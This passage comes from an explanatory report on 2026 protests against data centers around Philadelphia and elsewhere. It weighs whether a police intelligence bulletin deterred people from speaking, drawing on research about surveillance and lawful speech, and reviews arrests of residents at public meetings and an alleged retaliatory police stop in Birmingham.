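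Alex Bomstein, who directs the Clean Air Council, replied that on this schedule regulations would not come before fall 2027, and that a developer could act in the meantime. WHYY's *Philadelphia residents say they need a moratorium, not a task force* (2026) reports that more than 2,600 people had signed a petition for a freeze by then. Bomstein's objection is reasonable because a task force does not stop anyone from filing an application, though the mayor could answer that nobody had filed one.

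At the end of October, the coalition was still lobbying Council members, this time with costumed volunteers handing out flyers. No outlet had reported a moratorium bill by early December.

Opponents in the suburbs had more success. The developer Brian O'Neill withdrew a zoning appeal for his Upper Merion project on 19 October, two months after the township board rejected it. Philadelphia Magazine's *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* (2026) describes Patti Erickson, who had rallied her neighbors all spring and summer, whispering the news to other volunteers at a community food program. But O'Neill's lawyer said the developer had only changed tactics and would continue with lawsuits filed against the township in September. The Plymouth Township proposal was still pending.

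Data centers also became an issue in the November elections. Democrats won control of the state Senate, where several data center bills had stalled under Republicans, including one that would have let municipalities impose moratoria. WPSU's *What Democratic control in Harrisburg could mean for Pennsylvania data centers* (2026) quotes David Hess, a former state environment secretary, as saying that several seats changed hands because of data centers. The pollster Berwood Yost was more cautious, noting that the new majority is only 26 to 24 and that a chamber sometimes passes symbolic bills when its members know the other chamber will block them.

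### Whether the bulletin deterred anyone

All this activity shows that the movement was not silenced, but the bulletin may still have deterred some people. For example, if 250 people would have gone to City Hall in September and 50 of them stayed home because they feared the police, reporters would have seen a crowd of 200 and had no way of counting the rest.

The movement was also growing quickly for other reasons, so attendance in Philadelphia could have risen even if some people were afraid to come. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on a single day in July, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026).

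Some of the protesters worried that data centers' computers might be used for surveillance. Donna Greenberg, of Center City, told 6abc that she was afraid of data centers "having access to information through surveillance". Shawmar Pitts of Philly Thrive complained in a press release, quoted by WHYY, that the industry "powers surveillance". None of the people quoted in coverage of the rally mentioned the police bulletin, so perhaps many of them had never heard of it.

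Research on other kinds of surveillance gives some idea of what to expect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Penney chose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, using keywords from a list Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media. Views of these articles fell by nearly 30% after the disclosures, and the longer trend also turned downward.

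This is good evidence that people avoid lawful activity when they think the government is watching, since reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs is legal. But Penney measured reading, and people may react differently when posting opinions under their own names. Some of the drop could also be interest in terrorism returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing, which happened two months before the disclosures. Any effect in Philadelphia was probably much smaller, because the Snowden story led the news around the world for weeks, while only a handful of outlets covered the Philadelphia bulletin.

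The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested people's willingness to speak more directly in *Under Surveillance* (2016). She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. Some had first read a reminder that the government monitors online activity. The reminder mainly affected people who thought such surveillance was justified. They became less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them.

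If the same pattern holds for data centers, the bulletin would have had little effect on committed activists, who tend to think the monitoring is unjustified. Opponents also have less reason to feel outnumbered, since about 80% of Pennsylvania voters in an August Franklin and Marshall College poll said they would oppose a data center in their community, WPSU reports. People who trust the police and live somewhere that welcomes the project would be the most likely to go quiet. This is speculative because it applies one experiment about a foreign war to a local zoning dispute.

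Researchers find larger effects when they ask people what they would do. In a survey of more than 1,200 American internet users that Penney published in 2017, 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they knew the government was monitoring them. But people often predict their own behavior badly, and the respondents had to imagine being watched. Most residents of Plymouth Township presumably don't think about being monitored by an intelligence office in South Philadelphia when they post about a steel mill.

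A better test would compare local Facebook groups near Philadelphia with similar groups in places where police monitoring had not made the news, before and after 1 June. It would need to account for hearings and votes, which prompt bursts of comments regardless of police activity. It would also miss people who stopped posting but kept going to meetings. So far, nobody has the data to say whether the bulletin discouraged people from joining the debate.

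### Arrests and police stops elsewhere

Police in other states have acted directly against opponents of data centers. In *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), the news site Futurism counted at least 37 arrests in the United States between January and early August 2026, along with 12 cases in which police stepped in to keep protesters or speakers from confronting officials. The count seems to rest on news coverage, because Wilkins notes that cases of the second kind often go unreported and that the true number is probably much higher.

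Thirty-seven arrests is a small number for a movement that can hold 142 protests in a day. The number of public meetings may be a better comparison, because several of the best-documented arrests happened at meetings where residents had come to speak to their own officials. Nobody has counted these meetings.

Lux Claridge, a high school teacher in Emporia, Kansas, went to a city commission meeting on 22 July to speak against a hyperscale data center that a developer wanted to build on 1,000 acres of prairie near Claridge's home. The commissioners had warned the audience not to clap. Claridge clapped five times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kansas town drops charges against teacher arrested for clapping during public hearings* (2026), and refused to leave when police asked, saying "I have a right to speak" and then "Drag me out". Four officers carried the teacher out.

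Police held Claridge for eight hours, and the city brought charges of disorderly conduct and interfering with an officer. 404 Media's *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting* reports that the city later dropped the case because of unspecified "conflicts" and sent it to the county attorney for review. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors can refile the charges.

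A city may set rules for its meetings, and Claridge had been told to leave, but arresting someone over five claps still looks excessive. The city then moved its August meetings online and stopped taking public comment, citing death threats against commissioners. Residents could phone in their concerns, and the city planned to restore public comment in September. The change affected more people than the arrest did, because no one in Emporia could address the commission in person during those weeks.

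*The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), a column in The Blaze by the conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz, describes several more arrests. The table also includes one reported by Futurism.

| Person and place | What came before the arrest | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Blanchard, Claremore, Oklahoma | Exceeded a three-minute speaking limit | Trespassing |
| Ismael Arvizu, Imperial County, California | Applauded a speaker who threatened to start a recall petition | Trespassing, disturbing the peace, resisting arrest, threatening an official |
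| Pablo Payan, Hobart, Indiana | Refused to identify himself before speaking | Criminal trespass, disorderly conduct |
| Harley Delander, Dixon, Illinois | Organized a protest outside the home of a data center's promoter | Intimidation, stalking |

Horowitz sides with the people arrested, and the police might describe some of these events differently. Delander is charged with felonies, and police said his communications had made the promoter, a former state legislator, fear for his family's safety. After the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis, a protest at someone's house would understandably frighten them. It is up to a court to decide whether Delander threatened anyone.

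The most serious allegation about police conduct comes from Birmingham, Alabama, and did not involve an arrest. On 13 May 2026, Madelyn Greene, president of the Oxmoor neighborhood association, and another resident sued the city and Nebius over a 300-megawatt data center. (Nebius is also behind the disputed project in Vineland, New Jersey.) Four days later, two police officers stopped Greene on the way home from church.

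BirminghamWatch's *Oxmoor Leader Alleges Police Harassment After Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Greene's lawyer, Mark Parnell, called the stop retaliation in a letter to the city. According to the letter, Greene had committed no traffic violation and was following a route she had used for 22 years, which now passes the construction site. The officers said there had been complaints in the area about harassment of police. When Greene tried to record them on her phone, they left without giving their names or badge numbers. They issued no ticket or warning.

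The timing is suspicious, and the officers' departure is hard to explain if the stop was routine, but the account comes from one side of a lawsuit. The city would not comment, and the police department's press office was not available. Two days after the stop, a city spokesperson said the city had not been formally served with the lawsuit, which makes it a little less likely that the officers knew about the suit. The officers may have been watching the construction site and stopped whoever drove past. Parnell asked the city to preserve body camera footage and radio messages, which could settle much of the dispute.

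None of these cases is known to have begun with any intelligence bulletin. Horowitz accuses the authorities of inventing a vague threat and using it to justify arrests, but he does not identify any such arrest. He also attributes the monitoring in the Philadelphia bulletin to federal authorities, but the analysts worked for a center inside the city's police department. The arrests at meetings all had an obvious local trigger, such as a broken rule about clapping or speaking time. Delander's case comes closest to online monitoring because he organized his protest on Facebook, but police would have learned about a protest outside a politician's home without a bulletin.

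A bulletin could still have had an indirect effect. An officer who has read that disruptive protest is a sign of extremism might remove a noisy resident sooner than one who has not. Briefing notes or emails from before a meeting could show this, but they are hard to get. Emporia refused to show 404 Media the arrest report on Claridge. Claremore tried to charge Blanchard $17,125.44 for records about the data center and the arrest, but Oklahoma's attorney general told the city to drop the fee and hand over the records promptly, according to 404 Media's *Oklahoma Tells City It Can't Charge $17,125.44 for a Records Request*.
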